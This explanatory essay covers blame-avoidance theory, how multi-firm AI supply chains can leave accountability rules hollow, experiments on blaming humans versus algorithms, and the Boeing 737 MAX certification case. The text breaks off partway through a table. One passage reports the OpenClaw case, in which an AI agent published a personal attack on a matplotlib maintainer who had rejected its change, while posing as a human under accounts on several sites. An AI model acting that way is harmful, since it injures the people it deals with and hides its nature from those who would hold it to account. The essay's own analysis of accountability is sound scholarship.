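# Blame avoidance and how it can hollow out AI accountability rules

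## What blame avoidance is and where AI supply chains leave room for it

Blame avoidance is what people and organisations do, before or after a harm, to reduce the blame that reaches them. Political scientists have studied it since the 1980s, first in politicians defending unpopular measures and later in ministries, regulators, police forces and companies. It need not involve lying or breaking a rule. A minister who hands an awkward decision to an expert commission is avoiding blame, and so is a doctor who orders a scan only because not ordering it would look bad in court. Blame avoidance matters for artificial intelligence because several firms usually contribute to one AI system, and laws meant to hold those firms accountable for harm tend to fail when each can shift responsibility to another.

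Most of this literature goes back to Weaver (1986), *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, which argued that politicians put escaping blame for unpopular acts ahead of winning credit for popular ones. This is because voters have a "negativity bias", meaning that they react more strongly to losses, real or threatened, than to gains. A government that takes money from one group and gives the same amount to another therefore loses more support than it gains. Weaver derived several tactics from this, including keeping a subject off the agenda, finding a scapegoat and passing the buck. To avoid blame, politicians will even surrender discretion that would have earned them credit. When pensions rise automatically with inflation, for example, ministers can't announce a generous increase, but they also avoid having to defend a mean one.

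The asymmetry is probably weaker in companies, because they have no voters and their managers benefit from gains. But companies do face courts, regulators and customers, and the techniques carry over fairly easily.

In *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?*, Hood (2007) sorted those techniques into three families. One family, agency strategies, changes who is formally responsible. The simplest of these is delegation. For example, when a landlord hires a letting agent, a tenant with a broken boiler argues with the agent instead of the landlord. Another is partnership, which spreads responsibility across several parties. When four flatmates share the cleaning, no one in particular is responsible for a dirty oven.

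Policy strategies leave the responsible person in place and make the decision itself hard to fault. A call-centre worker who reads from the script has followed the protocol, even if the answer is useless. Herding means doing what everyone else does. A fund manager who buys the same shares as every rival may lose money, but the rivals will lose money too. A school that cancels its swimming trips for good goes further, because it stops doing the thing that might go wrong.

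Presentational strategies aim to change how other people see the event. A delivery firm blames the snow. A company publishes its bad results at six on a Friday evening. A restaurant says nothing about a terrible review and waits for newer ones to bury it. A supermarket that has sold spoiled meat changes the subject by announcing a large gift to the children's hospital in the same week.

### Before the harm and after it

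Which of these techniques works depends on timing. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, model blame avoidance as two consecutive games, the first played by Machiavelli's fox and the second by his lion. The fox acts before anything has gone wrong. An event in an official's field might pass unnoticed or become a scandal, and the fox tries to make the scandal less likely and to be well placed if it happens anyway. The lion acts in public once the scandal has broken, and tries to make it more likely that the scandal ends without a resignation or a ruined reputation.

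Agency and policy strategies are mainly used by the fox, who prepares for blame in advance, because delegating responsibility after a disaster is not credible. By then, the remaining options are mostly talk and gestures, such as a justification, an inquiry, a symbolic reform or perhaps the demotion of a subordinate.

Early delegation pays off late, and parole decisions show how. Officials who decide alone on the release of dangerous prisoners have one line of defence when a released man kills somebody, namely that the decision was reasonable. Officials who set up an expert commission beforehand can say that the experts recommended release. The commission can point to the psychologist's report, and the psychologist to the prison's file. All of these people had a formal part in the decision before the killing, and that is what makes the pointing credible. The delegation has enlarged the set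 of people who can plausibly take the blame, and the official can choose among them after seeing how the story develops. (How much blame really moves with a delegated decision is an empirical matter, on which there are laboratory experiments.)

An official who delegates a task cannot easily claim credit if it succeeds. Delegation also requires formal authority, which the people given the task may contest, and nobody can delegate everything. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect to find most of these arrangements in fields where the risk of blame is high.

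They acknowledge that this is hard to prove. An official can hide behind a fragmented structure without having built it. And if an official heads off blame successfully, there is no scandal, so the most successful cases leave the least evidence to study. They suggest comparing fields that differ in blame risk, or tracing a structure back to the decisions that created it. The same difficulty applies to companies, because a contract chain that shields a firm is not, on its own, evidence that anyone designed it to do so.

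### Six British risk regimes

Demands for openness are a good test of the theory, because an organisation that must publish more can be blamed for more. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) studied how Britain regulated six risks: radon gas in homes, dangerous dogs, road accidents, benzene in the air, pesticide residues in food and water, and the release of convicted child sex offenders. Only the organisations handling benzene, pesticides and the release of offenders had come under strong pressure to be more open, and the study asked whether they simply complied, adopted new forms but carried on as before, or retreated step by step.

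Hood and Rothstein found some of each, along with a good deal of what they call "blame prevention reengineering". The clearest case is that of sex offenders. From 1997 the police had to keep a register of offenders' names and addresses, so a new attack by someone on the register would look like a police failure. Police, probation and welfare agencies began to assess offenders jointly so that no agency would take the blame alone if a child died. They adopted written checklists, which many of the officials interviewed said would also serve as a defence. To be safe, assessors classed many people as high risk, and a few local councils then refused to house them.

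In the case of benzene, the British government avoided blame mainly through timing. Scientists had known for almost thirty years that benzene causes cancer, yet Britain set no target for it until the 1990s. That target would take effect only in 2004, by which time new engines and fuels would probably have met it anyway. Central government also made local councils responsible for managing air quality, and a council that missed the target could cite its action plan in its defence.

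Across the three cases, Hood and Rothstein identify six kinds of response: delay, rebuttal, reorganisation, the withdrawal of a service, protocols, and "prebuttal", which means preparing an excuse before the accusation. Three cases are few, and they call their conclusions tentative, but one finding applies directly to supply chains. Every organisation in a field can become more open while the field as a whole becomes harder to understand, because reorganisation and subcontracting add parties faster than disclosure explains them. Hood's 2007 article argues more generally that when transparency rules meet blame avoidance, they may achieve nothing, produce side effects or even backfire.

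In the drinking water case, by contrast, shifting the blame produced real openness. Ministers had told the state-owned water suppliers that they could exceed a strict European limit on pesticides as long as they met looser, health-based ones. When the government privatised water in England and Wales in 1989, it shed direct responsibility for the water supply and no longer had a reason to keep the figures quiet. Monitoring became compulsory, the breaches became public, and the companies spent about £2 billion on compliance, at their customers' expense. The joint assessments of sex offenders likewise led agencies to share information they had rarely shared before.

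Hood gives this point more emphasis in his later book *The Blame Game*, where he stresses that blame can be useful. Some blame avoidance is useful too, because people who fear blame want to know exactly which duties are theirs and will get the answer in writing. A wish to avoid blame is therefore a poor test of whether an arrangement is bad, and a better test is whether anyone has to answer when something goes wrong.

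### Accountability and the hollow regime

The usual definition of accountability comes from the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, and *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or the public. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

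If any part is missing, the rest does little. A company can post a long transparency document on its website, but if nobody has the power to ask follow-up questions, the company alone decides what to explain. A regulator that can ask questions but can't impose penalties will get polite replies and little change. A hollow regime is therefore a set of rules under which no one has to explain, be judged or bear consequences, whether or not firms meet their formal duties. The rules may still be long and exacting. Hollowness concerns what happens after a breach or a harm, so someone who reads only the statutes will often miss it.

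The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people or firms contributed. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of "responsible": having caused something, having a role with duties attached, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. In these terms, many contributors helped cause the outcome, but it is hard to hold any of them legally liable.

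*The Unaccountability Machine* (Dan Davies, 2024) uses the term "accountability sink" for a procedure or system that absorbs complaints so that no identifiable person has to answer for a decision. For example, a driver might appeal against a parking fine through a web form and receive an automatic refusal from an address that accepts no replies.

In a moral crumple zone, by contrast, a human operator takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term by analogy with the front of a car, which crumples to protect the passengers. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. This can look like accountability because the forum does find someone to judge.

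### One AI product, from data to claimant

AI leaves unusual room for blame avoidance because so many parties are involved. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers, searched public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and found links among about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 when those that appear only rarely are excluded. The real network is denser, because private deals don't appear in public documents.

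In an invented example, a health insurer uses an AI system to decide claims for home nursing. A data supplier sold the old claims records used to build the system, a developer trained the general model, and a software firm adapted that model to insurance claims. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study with funding from Microsoft, calls the software firm the "deployer". The European Union's AI Act uses that word for the insurer, the party that uses the system on other people, which is the sense used here. The last column of the table follows ordinary software terms.

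| Party | Can see | Can control | Can disclaim by contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Where the records came from and which are missing | Selection and labelling of records | Accuracy; fitness for any particular use |
| Developer | Test results and known weaknesses of the model | Training, safeguards, terms of access | Whatever customers build with the model |
| Software firm | Its own changes to the model | Adaptation, default settings, tests on sample claims | Faults in the model; the insurer's decisions |
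| Insurer (deployer) | Claims, refusals, complaints | Whether to use the system, when to refuse, who reviews | Little towards its customers, though it may call the output a mere recommendation |
| Claimant | A letter of refusal | Whether to appeal | Nothing |

Suppose the system starts refusing people with a rare nerve disease, and no party has the whole explanation. The supplier's records came from hospitals that seldom treat the disease. The developer knows that the model handles unfamiliar cases badly. The software firm has set the system to refuse when in doubt. The insurer sees refusals rise and thinks the software is catching fraud.

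Reed and colleagues draw on 2023 work by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh on accountability in AI supply chains. They give three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the firm at the end of the chain. Suppliers may keep the risk confidential, they may not know they have created it, or it may arise only when the components are combined, as it does here. Nobody controls the whole chain, so Reed and colleagues object to placing every duty on one party, which would then be liable for things it could not know about or prevent. They would keep the regulated user, in this case the insurer, primarily responsible and hold the others responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

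This is fair between the firms, but it may be less attractive to the claimant because the firms can argue about each of the four measures. The insurer's ignorance is also partly its own choice. It could have made disclosure a condition of purchase or found another supplier, though a small insurer may have had little bargaining power against a dominant developer.

A contract between two companies does not usually bind a patient who never signed it, but its disclaimers can still hinder the patient's claim indirectly. A cap on what the insurer can recover from the software firm gives the insurer a reason to fight the claim. A confidentiality clause keeps the developer's test results secret until a court orders their release, and few people will pursue a lawsuit that far over a nursing bill. Every disclaimer also helps a lawyer argue that the duty lay with someone else.

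### What a firm would pay for such a structure

A firm might want a chain of this kind even if it adds nothing to safety, because it can reduce the firm's expected liability. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an AI system causes a harm that costs 10 million. With one supplier and one contract, the injured people have a 60% chance of attributing the harm to the firm and recovering the whole loss, so the firm's expected liability is 0.60 × 10 million = 6 million. If its lawyers divide the work among a subsidiary, a contractor and a licensor, with disclaimers throughout, and the chance of attribution drops to 15%, the expected liability drops to 0.15 × 10 million = 1.5 million.

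A firm that looks only at expected cost would pay up to 4.5 million for the new structure. The harm still costs 10 million, but the victims' expected share of that cost has risen from 4 million to 8.5 million.

This assumes the harm is certain. Once its probability is included, the divided arrangement also reduces the firm's incentive to be careful. If the harm has a 10% chance of happening and an extra round of testing would cut that to 5%, the testing prevents an expected loss of 500,000. It saves the firm 0.05 × 6 million = 300,000 in expected liability under the simple arrangement, but only 0.05 × 1.5 million = 75,000 under the divided one. If the testing costs 200,000, it is worth doing because it prevents a larger expected loss, but the firm will do it only under the simple arrangement.

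A court could restore the incentive by raising the award to 40 million, since 15% of 40 million is again 6 million, but a judge would find it hard to justify that award for a loss of 10 million. It is easier to change what victims must prove or whom they can collect from. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. Joint and several liability lets an injured person recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, who can then settle their shares with each other.

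The calculation leaves out reputation, insurance and the chance that the firm goes bankrupt first. It also doesn't show that any AI company has bought such a structure for this purpose. Cen and colleagues attribute the growth of the supply chain to specialisation, which is efficient, and that is surely the main reason. But a firm can adopt an arrangement for efficiency and then keep it, or resist changes to it, because of the 4.5 million.

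### Whether accountability can be impossible

Nguyen and colleagues argue that some configurations of actors, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", because they contain no one who could be the answering party. They call this constitutive unaccountability. Most writers instead treat the gaps in AI accountability as obstacles that better audits or laws could remove.

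The team searched one database for papers on AI and unaccountability, which gave 472 results, and kept 15 papers after screening and following up citations. They then reread 27 interviews with AI professionals (13 technical, 7 legal and 7 from social and ethical fields) that they had collected for a broader project. From the papers and interviews, they built a list of 20 conditions, each with a diagnostic question, such as whether anyone can trace a bad outcome to a specific decision, data source or person. They applied the questions to one case, OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, and found 17 of the 20 conditions.

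An OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. It had accounts on several sites under a human-seeming identity, and the person who ran it stayed unidentified for over a week. The software's licence disclaimed liability all along the supply chain. About a quarter of the online comments the maintainer saw took the agent's side.

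This is thin evidence of impossibility. The interviewers did not ask directly about unaccountability, one team member coded all the transcripts, and Nguyen and colleagues concede that their score of 17 may partly reflect their choice of an extreme case. The interviews are better evidence of a simpler problem. In 20 coded passages, practitioners had little or no contact with the standards that applied to them, a condition that none of the 15 papers had discussed. Accountability rules can therefore become hollow without anyone deliberately avoiding blame, because the people they cover have never heard of them.

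The larger claim is also narrower than it first appears. Nguyen and colleagues place their conditions on a continuum. Some could be fixed with existing measures, such as naming a responsible person inside the firm. Most would need new rules or different incentives, which is politically hard but possible. At the far end are conditions that nothing could fix, such as an AI system's inability to experience punishment or remorse. Porter and colleagues agree that AI systems can bear neither legal nor moral responsibility, but add that people and institutions can bear both. So the impossibility applies only to holding the software itself to account, which few people had hoped to do.

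The obvious reply is that human decisions about design and deployment can still be examined, however the software behaves. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the premise that people with agency invent and build AI supply chains, and could build them differently. In the OpenClaw case, somebody wrote the agent's default template, which includes the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone", and somebody else started the agent and left it running. A court could ask both of them why. Nguyen and colleagues themselves accept that the law could make human parties liable regardless of fault, or restrict the use of such systems.

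The reply underrates the work of finding the person responsible. A forum can examine a decision only if it knows who made it and can get the records, and in the OpenClaw case nobody could do either for over a week. Their paper explains well that different obstacles block different forums. Trade secrecy keeps the public out but may not stop a regulator with powers of disclosure, and a disclaimer that matters in court does nothing to protect a reputation. The OpenClaw operator could stay hidden because the agent ran without registration, and whether to require registration is also a decision that people make.

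## Does delegating a decision reduce the blame? The experiments

An official who sets up an expert commission, or an insurer that buys its claims software from another firm, is protected from blame only if other people then blame the commission or the software firm. For a long time political scientists mostly assumed that this would happen. Experiments have since tested the assumption, first with human delegates and then with machines. Laboratory results for human delegates give it good support, but the results for machines conflict.

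### A game with a delegate

In the best-known test, reported in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), students in Zurich played a game for real money. Four players share 20 points. One of them, the decider, can choose a fair split, which gives everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gives the decider and a second player 9 each and the other two 1 each. The decider can also hand the choice to the second player, who must then make it. Then one of the remaining two players, drawn at random, can give up one point to take up to seven points from the other players, in any combination. The points taken measure blame.

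The second player gains exactly as much from the unfair split as the decider does, and has no extra information. Bartling and Fischbacher designed the game this way to rule out legitimate reasons for delegating, such as the delegate's greater expertise.

| What happened | Points taken from the decider | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| Decider chose the unfair split and had no option to delegate | 3.70 | 0.42 |
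| Decider chose the unfair split despite having that option | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Decider delegated, and the second player chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Decider delegated to a die, which came up unfair | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating cut the decider's punishment by about 70% and was also the most profitable move. Four in ten delegates chose the unfair split, so a decider who delegated could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points after punishment. Choosing the unfair split directly earned 9 − 4.27 = 4.73, slightly less than being fair. Many players seem to have worked this out, since 56% of deciders delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it wasn't. In a ten-round version, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and the victims kept sparing the delegators to the end.

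Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility based on how much a player's move raised the chance of an unfair split. At the start of the main game, that chance was about 39%, because deciders chose the unfair split themselves in 17% of groups and delegates chose it in another 22%. Once a decider had delegated, the chance was 40%. Delegating added one percentage point, and the delegate's choice added another 60 to bring it to 100%, so the delegator was about 2% responsible, if the victims guessed these odds correctly. Victims actually gave delegators a quarter of the punishment, but the measure still predicted punishment better than rival measures based on unequal payoffs or the players' intentions.

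Delegation did not leave the victims worse off in this game. The unfair split came up in 39% of groups with delegation and 38% without it, presumably because delegates feared punishment too. Punishment can't deter a die, however. The responsibility measure puts all the blame for a bad roll on the decider who used the die, since chance can't be responsible. Yet even with nobody else to punish, those deciders lost 2.98 points, against 4.64 for deciders who chose the unfair split openly in the same version of the game.

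Some firms openly sell this service. Bartling and Fischbacher quote the McShane Group, a consultancy that supplies temporary executives to companies in trouble. It advertised that the permanent leadership could later take over "untainted by any residual negative feelings" towards the person who had made the cuts.

### Machines as delegates

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether delegating to a machine, which has no pay to lose, shields people from blame better than delegating to a person. Their 149 participants at a German university each solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was a fellow participant for about half of them and, for the rest, an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could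 raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, or 4 euros.

After a bad result, choosers in the machine group received an average of 8.53 units if they had relied on their own work and 12.96 if they had delegated to the algorithm. (Both figures are positive because participants, on average, gave money even to people who had cost them money.) The difference, worth about 44 cents, is only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). In the human group, the averages were 7.29 and 8.26, which are not significantly different.

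Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine may shield people from blame better than delegating to a person, but they report no test of the difference between the two groups. Their p-values imply that the machine discount is about 3.5 units larger than the human one, a gap that would arise by chance roughly one time in five. They call the result a first indication, which seems right. Participants did not exploit the discount either, as the shares who delegated to the algorithm (56%) and to a person (46%) also did not differ significantly.

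Oddly, human delegates gave no protection here, though they gave a lot in Zurich. One possible reason is that the German participants could adjust only the chooser's pay, so they couldn't punish the delegate instead. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bartling and Fischbacher describe a 2011 experiment by Coffman in which people punished a player less for acting through an intermediary, even though they could punish nobody else. It probably matters more that a delegate who takes 9 points does so deliberately, unlike one who gets a puzzle wrong.

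Two large surveys about blame for government failures produced conflicting results. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) described administrative errors to 1,098 Chinese citizens and varied whether officials or AI had made them. Respondents blamed the authorities less when AI had made or assisted in the error. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination by a public body in a preregistered survey. Respondents held the public body to the same standard whether an algorithm or a human had discriminated, but they assigned it more responsibility for an algorithm developed in-house than for one developed outside.

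### Judges who follow an algorithm

In criminal courts, algorithms usually only advise judges. Legal scholars have worried that a judge who follows a risk score can deflect blame onto it if things go wrong, while a judge who overrules it will look reckless. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested both concerns on 2,765 people across two American samples. Every respondent read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. The judge decided alone in some versions, and in others followed or overruled a recommendation from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

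Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Respondents blamed a judge who had followed it 9% more than one who had decided alone, and a judge who had overruled it 6% more. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge. Advice from a probation officer had the same effect as advice from the algorithm. All these effects are small (between 0.16 and 0.28 standard deviations), and they did not change how likely respondents were to vote for the judge. In a later sample of 1,423 people, the effects were in the same direction but were not statistically significant. The safest reading is that the algorithm made no meaningful difference to how much people blamed the judge.

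A possible reason is that many respondents in the later sample thought a judge who agreed with the algorithm had abdicated responsibility, and those respondents blamed the judge more. One comment read, "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that perceived abdication accounts for about two thirds of the effect of following the algorithm on blame, though they warn that the estimate is not very robust. Respondents who trusted experts most blamed a judge who had overruled the algorithm about 33% more than those who trusted experts least did.

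Judges may not know any of this. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's 2023 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from the algorithm raised the likelihood of a lenient decision by about 50% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges expect to receive less of the blame if they follow the recommendation and a released defendant offends. The simplest alternative explanation is that judges think the algorithm is accurate. But if Albright is right, blame avoidance can change officials' decisions even when it doesn't work, as long as they believe it does.

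Company managers also appear to believe that delegating a decision reduces the blame, although they trust machines less than people for this. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, asked experienced managers to forecast sales after receiving advice from a marketing expert or an AI system. Some advisers had a strong enough reputation that a manager's boss would accept relying on them as an excuse, and others had a weak one. Managers used advice from reputable advisers partly to share responsibility, but when the adviser's reputation was weak, they concentrated on getting the forecast right. They preferred to share responsibility with a human, except when they found the AI easy to deal with socially. Today's models hold a conversation far better than a forecasting tool did, so this preference for humans may not last.

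### Employees paired with AI

Working with a machine may even increase a person's blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with a total of 1,801 English speakers. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a serious mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. One member was a human employee, and the other was either another employee or an AI system. The story didn't show which of them had caused the mistake. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

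The employee's share was 7 to 14 points higher (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations) when the partner was an AI system. In one study, observers gave the employee about 65 points when the partner was an AI system and 51 to 54 when it was a colleague. The effect also appeared when participants imagined being the employee, even though people usually excuse themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI system as less free to choose than a human. In the study that tested this, perceived freedom accounted for a little under half of the effect.

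None of the four studies was preregistered, but the slider is the bigger problem because every point that a participant takes from the AI system goes to the employee. Participants who think that software can't be responsible for anything, and that the bank or the software supplier is to blame, can't record that view. The apparent moral crumple zone may therefore be an artifact of the slider.

### Why the results conflict

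| Study | Respondents | Whom respondents could blame | Role of the machine | Blame compared with no machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | 149, Germany | The delegator | Does the task | Less, by 4.43 units on a scale from −40 to 40 |
| Tao and colleagues | 1,098, China | Government authorities | Decides or assists | Less |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | 2,483, Netherlands | The public body | Produces the decision | The same |
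| Ozer and colleagues | 2,765 and then 1,423, United States | The judge and the advisers, separately | Advises | 9% more, then no significant difference |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | 1,801 English speakers | The employee or the partner, on one slider | Shares the work | More, by 7 to 14 points out of 100 |

Country is the most visible difference between the surveys, and its effect is the hardest to assess. Chinese respondents excused the authorities and Dutch respondents did not, but the Chinese survey was about administrative errors and the Dutch one was about discrimination, which people may forgive less easily whoever commits it. Dutch respondents also had recent memories of a scandal in which the tax authority, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. Nationality is only a guess at why the results differ until someone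 runs the same survey in both countries.

Who is being judged matters more. In the German experiment the chooser had no duty to solve the puzzles in person, whereas deciding cases is a judge's job. People who blame a machine less can also blame the company behind it more. The review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* describes research on customer service in which people held a robot less responsible than a human worker for the same mistake, but held the company more responsible. It reports the opposite for discrimination, where people were less inclined to blame an organisation if the discrimination came from an algorithm. So knowing that people blame machines less is little help in predicting how much they will blame the company.

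Blame also depends on the machine's role. A judge who receives advice still makes the decision, and respondents could blame the algorithm without letting the judge off. Blame seems to work more like a fixed sum when the human and the machine act independently. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) gave 628 people stories of this kind from driving, medicine and the military. Respondents blamed whichever party had broken a rule, human or machine, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. But Tao and colleagues found a discount even where AI had only assisted. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, an experiment with 198 people, respondents blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes.

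For AI supply chains, the most important factor is whether an outside supplier built the system. The Dutch respondents did not blame a public body less for using an algorithm, but they did blame it less if it had not built the algorithm itself. Outsourcing, an agency strategy in Hood's sense, therefore gives a public body that wants to limit blame a reason to buy a system instead of building one, even if its own staff could build a better one. This finding comes from a single survey, though, and is worth replicating.

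Making a system explainable may not change how much people blame those involved. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that explainability had no effect on how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. Judgments about fairness and harm, however, raised the blame on designers and users.

### Delegation in European and British politics

Outside the laboratory, delegates have their own interests and newspapers choose what to cover. For *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation*, Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues (2023) searched 348 articles in German, French and Austrian newspapers and the *Guardian*, and collected 424 statements assigning blame for two European Union policies. For each policy, the member states had switched from one kind of delegate to another, so the researchers could compare the blame in the year after each arrangement began.

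During the euro crisis, governments first ran the rescue of indebted states through funds they controlled, and later relied more on the European Central Bank, which is independent of them. The total amount of blame hardly changed, but the share aimed at member states fell from 62% to 34%, while the central bank's share rose from 8% to 43%. Germany's finance minister was among the bank's critics.

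At the Mediterranean border, governments switched from relying on Frontex, the EU's own border agency, to relying on the Libyan coast guard, which is outside the EU. The member states' share of the blame stayed at roughly a third, but the number of blame statements fell from 164 to 59. Newspapers still reported the suffering of migrants at sea, but they increasingly treated it as something happening outside the EU, and so blamed fewer people for it. Governments mostly kept quiet and didn't need to accuse the coast guard.

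Both crises had eased by the second period, which alone could explain a drop in blame. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues reply that blame fell in only one of the two cases and changed direction only in the other. That is reasonable, but the two crises may not have eased at the same rate. A company that sells software to a government is both independent and an outsider. The study predicts that this combination would divert blame and reduce the total, but neither case tested it. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues conclude that governments should not delegate to such bodies unless they add another form of accountability to make up for what is lost.

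Delegation reduced the blame on ministers much less in two British exam failures. In Scotland in 2000, almost 17,000 school-leavers received missing or incomplete results. In England in 2002, exam boards moved grade boundaries too far, and 1,945 candidates later had to be given better grades. In *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007) scored the level of blame in about 100 days of newspaper coverage of each failure and checked whether ministers' responses changed the next day's score.

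Talking did little to calm the coverage. None of the eleven Scottish responses tested had a measurable effect. In England, seven out of twelve did, but two of those, both early denials, made things worse. Of the five that calmed the coverage, four included remedial action. Announcing an inquiry, supposedly the classic way to bury a problem, had little immediate effect in either country. These results rest on a next-day score, which can't detect a strategy that works over months.

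England had also delegated more, with three exam boards under a regulator, whereas a single body ran the Scottish exams. Yet the English education secretary, Estelle Morris, resigned on day 71, while her Scottish counterpart only changed jobs in a reshuffle. Morris had sacked the head of the regulator on day 45, and he responded by accusing ministers of interference, which started a new round of blame. Delegates in the Zurich game couldn't make such accusations. Two cases can't establish a rule, and Hood and colleagues admit that the ministers' personalities may explain a good deal, but a human scapegoat who knows what happened is clearly a risk.

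In 2020, when British students could not sit their exams because of the pandemic, the English regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set A-level grades. *The algorithm will screw you*, a study of the reaction on Twitter, found that people most often wrote about the algorithm as if it acted independently. They also blamed Ofqual and the government, so using the algorithm deflected at most some of the blame.

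### Opinion and proof

Participants in all the experiments knew who had done what. The Zurich players saw every move, and the American respondents knew that the judge had followed the algorithm. Even the bank stories, which left the cause open, stated that an audit had traced the mistake to the team. A patient whose insurer refuses a claim doesn't know who did what. The experiments therefore measure how far people excuse a delegator when they know the facts, but not how much protection the delegator gets when the facts stay hidden. Judging by the Libyan case, that protection may be large.

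Most of the surveys also measure blame that has no consequences for anyone. Ozer's respondents blamed the judge a little more but would have voted the same way. Participants in the Zurich and German experiments did move real money, but only a few francs or euros.

Public opinion affects companies through customers, elected politicians and, in some countries, juries, but courts and regulators need proof. A claimant usually has to show that the defendant owed a duty, broke it and so caused the loss. Delegation can therefore protect an organisation less than the experiments suggest, because an employer is generally liable for what its staff do wrong at work, however much the public sympathises with it. It can also protect an organisation far more, because a public body that every survey respondent holds fully responsible may still pay nothing if the claimant can't obtain the supplier's test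 results. The invented firm that divided its work among several companies would have cut its expected liability by just as much if the entire public had blamed it.

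## Boeing's 737 MAX: certification delegated to the manufacturer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this system and entered service in May 2017. Within two years, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Unlike the participants in the delegation experiments, the FAA often didn't know what its delegates had done. A congressional committee later obtained Boeing's internal emails and test records, so outsiders can now see why.

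### How a manufacturer certifies its own aircraft

A manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which covers the design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which safety standards apply and how the company will show that the aircraft meets them. Company engineers then run the tests and write the analyses. Someone must formally find that the design complies with each standard, and the FAA decides which findings its own engineers will make and which to delegate. After all the findings are made, the FAA issues the type certificate. Each finished aircraft later needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the FAA can delegate that step too.

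Boeing employees known as authorized representatives make the delegated findings, but their signatures count as the FAA's. The FAA used to appoint representatives individually. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, through which it authorises the company as a whole to run a unit of representatives under FAA supervision.

The MAX was also easier to certify than a new aircraft would have been. Boeing presented it as the twelfth derivative of a 1967 design, so it needed only an amended certificate, and the review focused on what had changed. The FAA excused Boeing from installing a modern crew-alerting system, common in newly certified types since 1982, after Boeing argued that doing so would be impractical and expensive.

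The FAA and Boeing knew about the conflict of interest by 2015. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a settlement that year of 13 FAA enforcement investigations, some of which had found that Boeing's representatives were serving Boeing instead of the FAA. Boeing promised that the two heads of the unit would stop advocating for the company, and paid $12 million, about 0.015% of its gross profit over the years in which most of the violations occurred. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

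### How MCAS got through

The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and mounted in a different position, which made the plane unstable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down without any command from the pilot. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down when there was no need to.

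Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so that requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million on this contract alone.

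| When | What people at Boeing knew or did | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and called the result "catastrophic" | No sign that anyone passed it on, though at least four authorized representatives knew |
| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid more certification work and training | No sign that the representative who agreed to this told the FAA |
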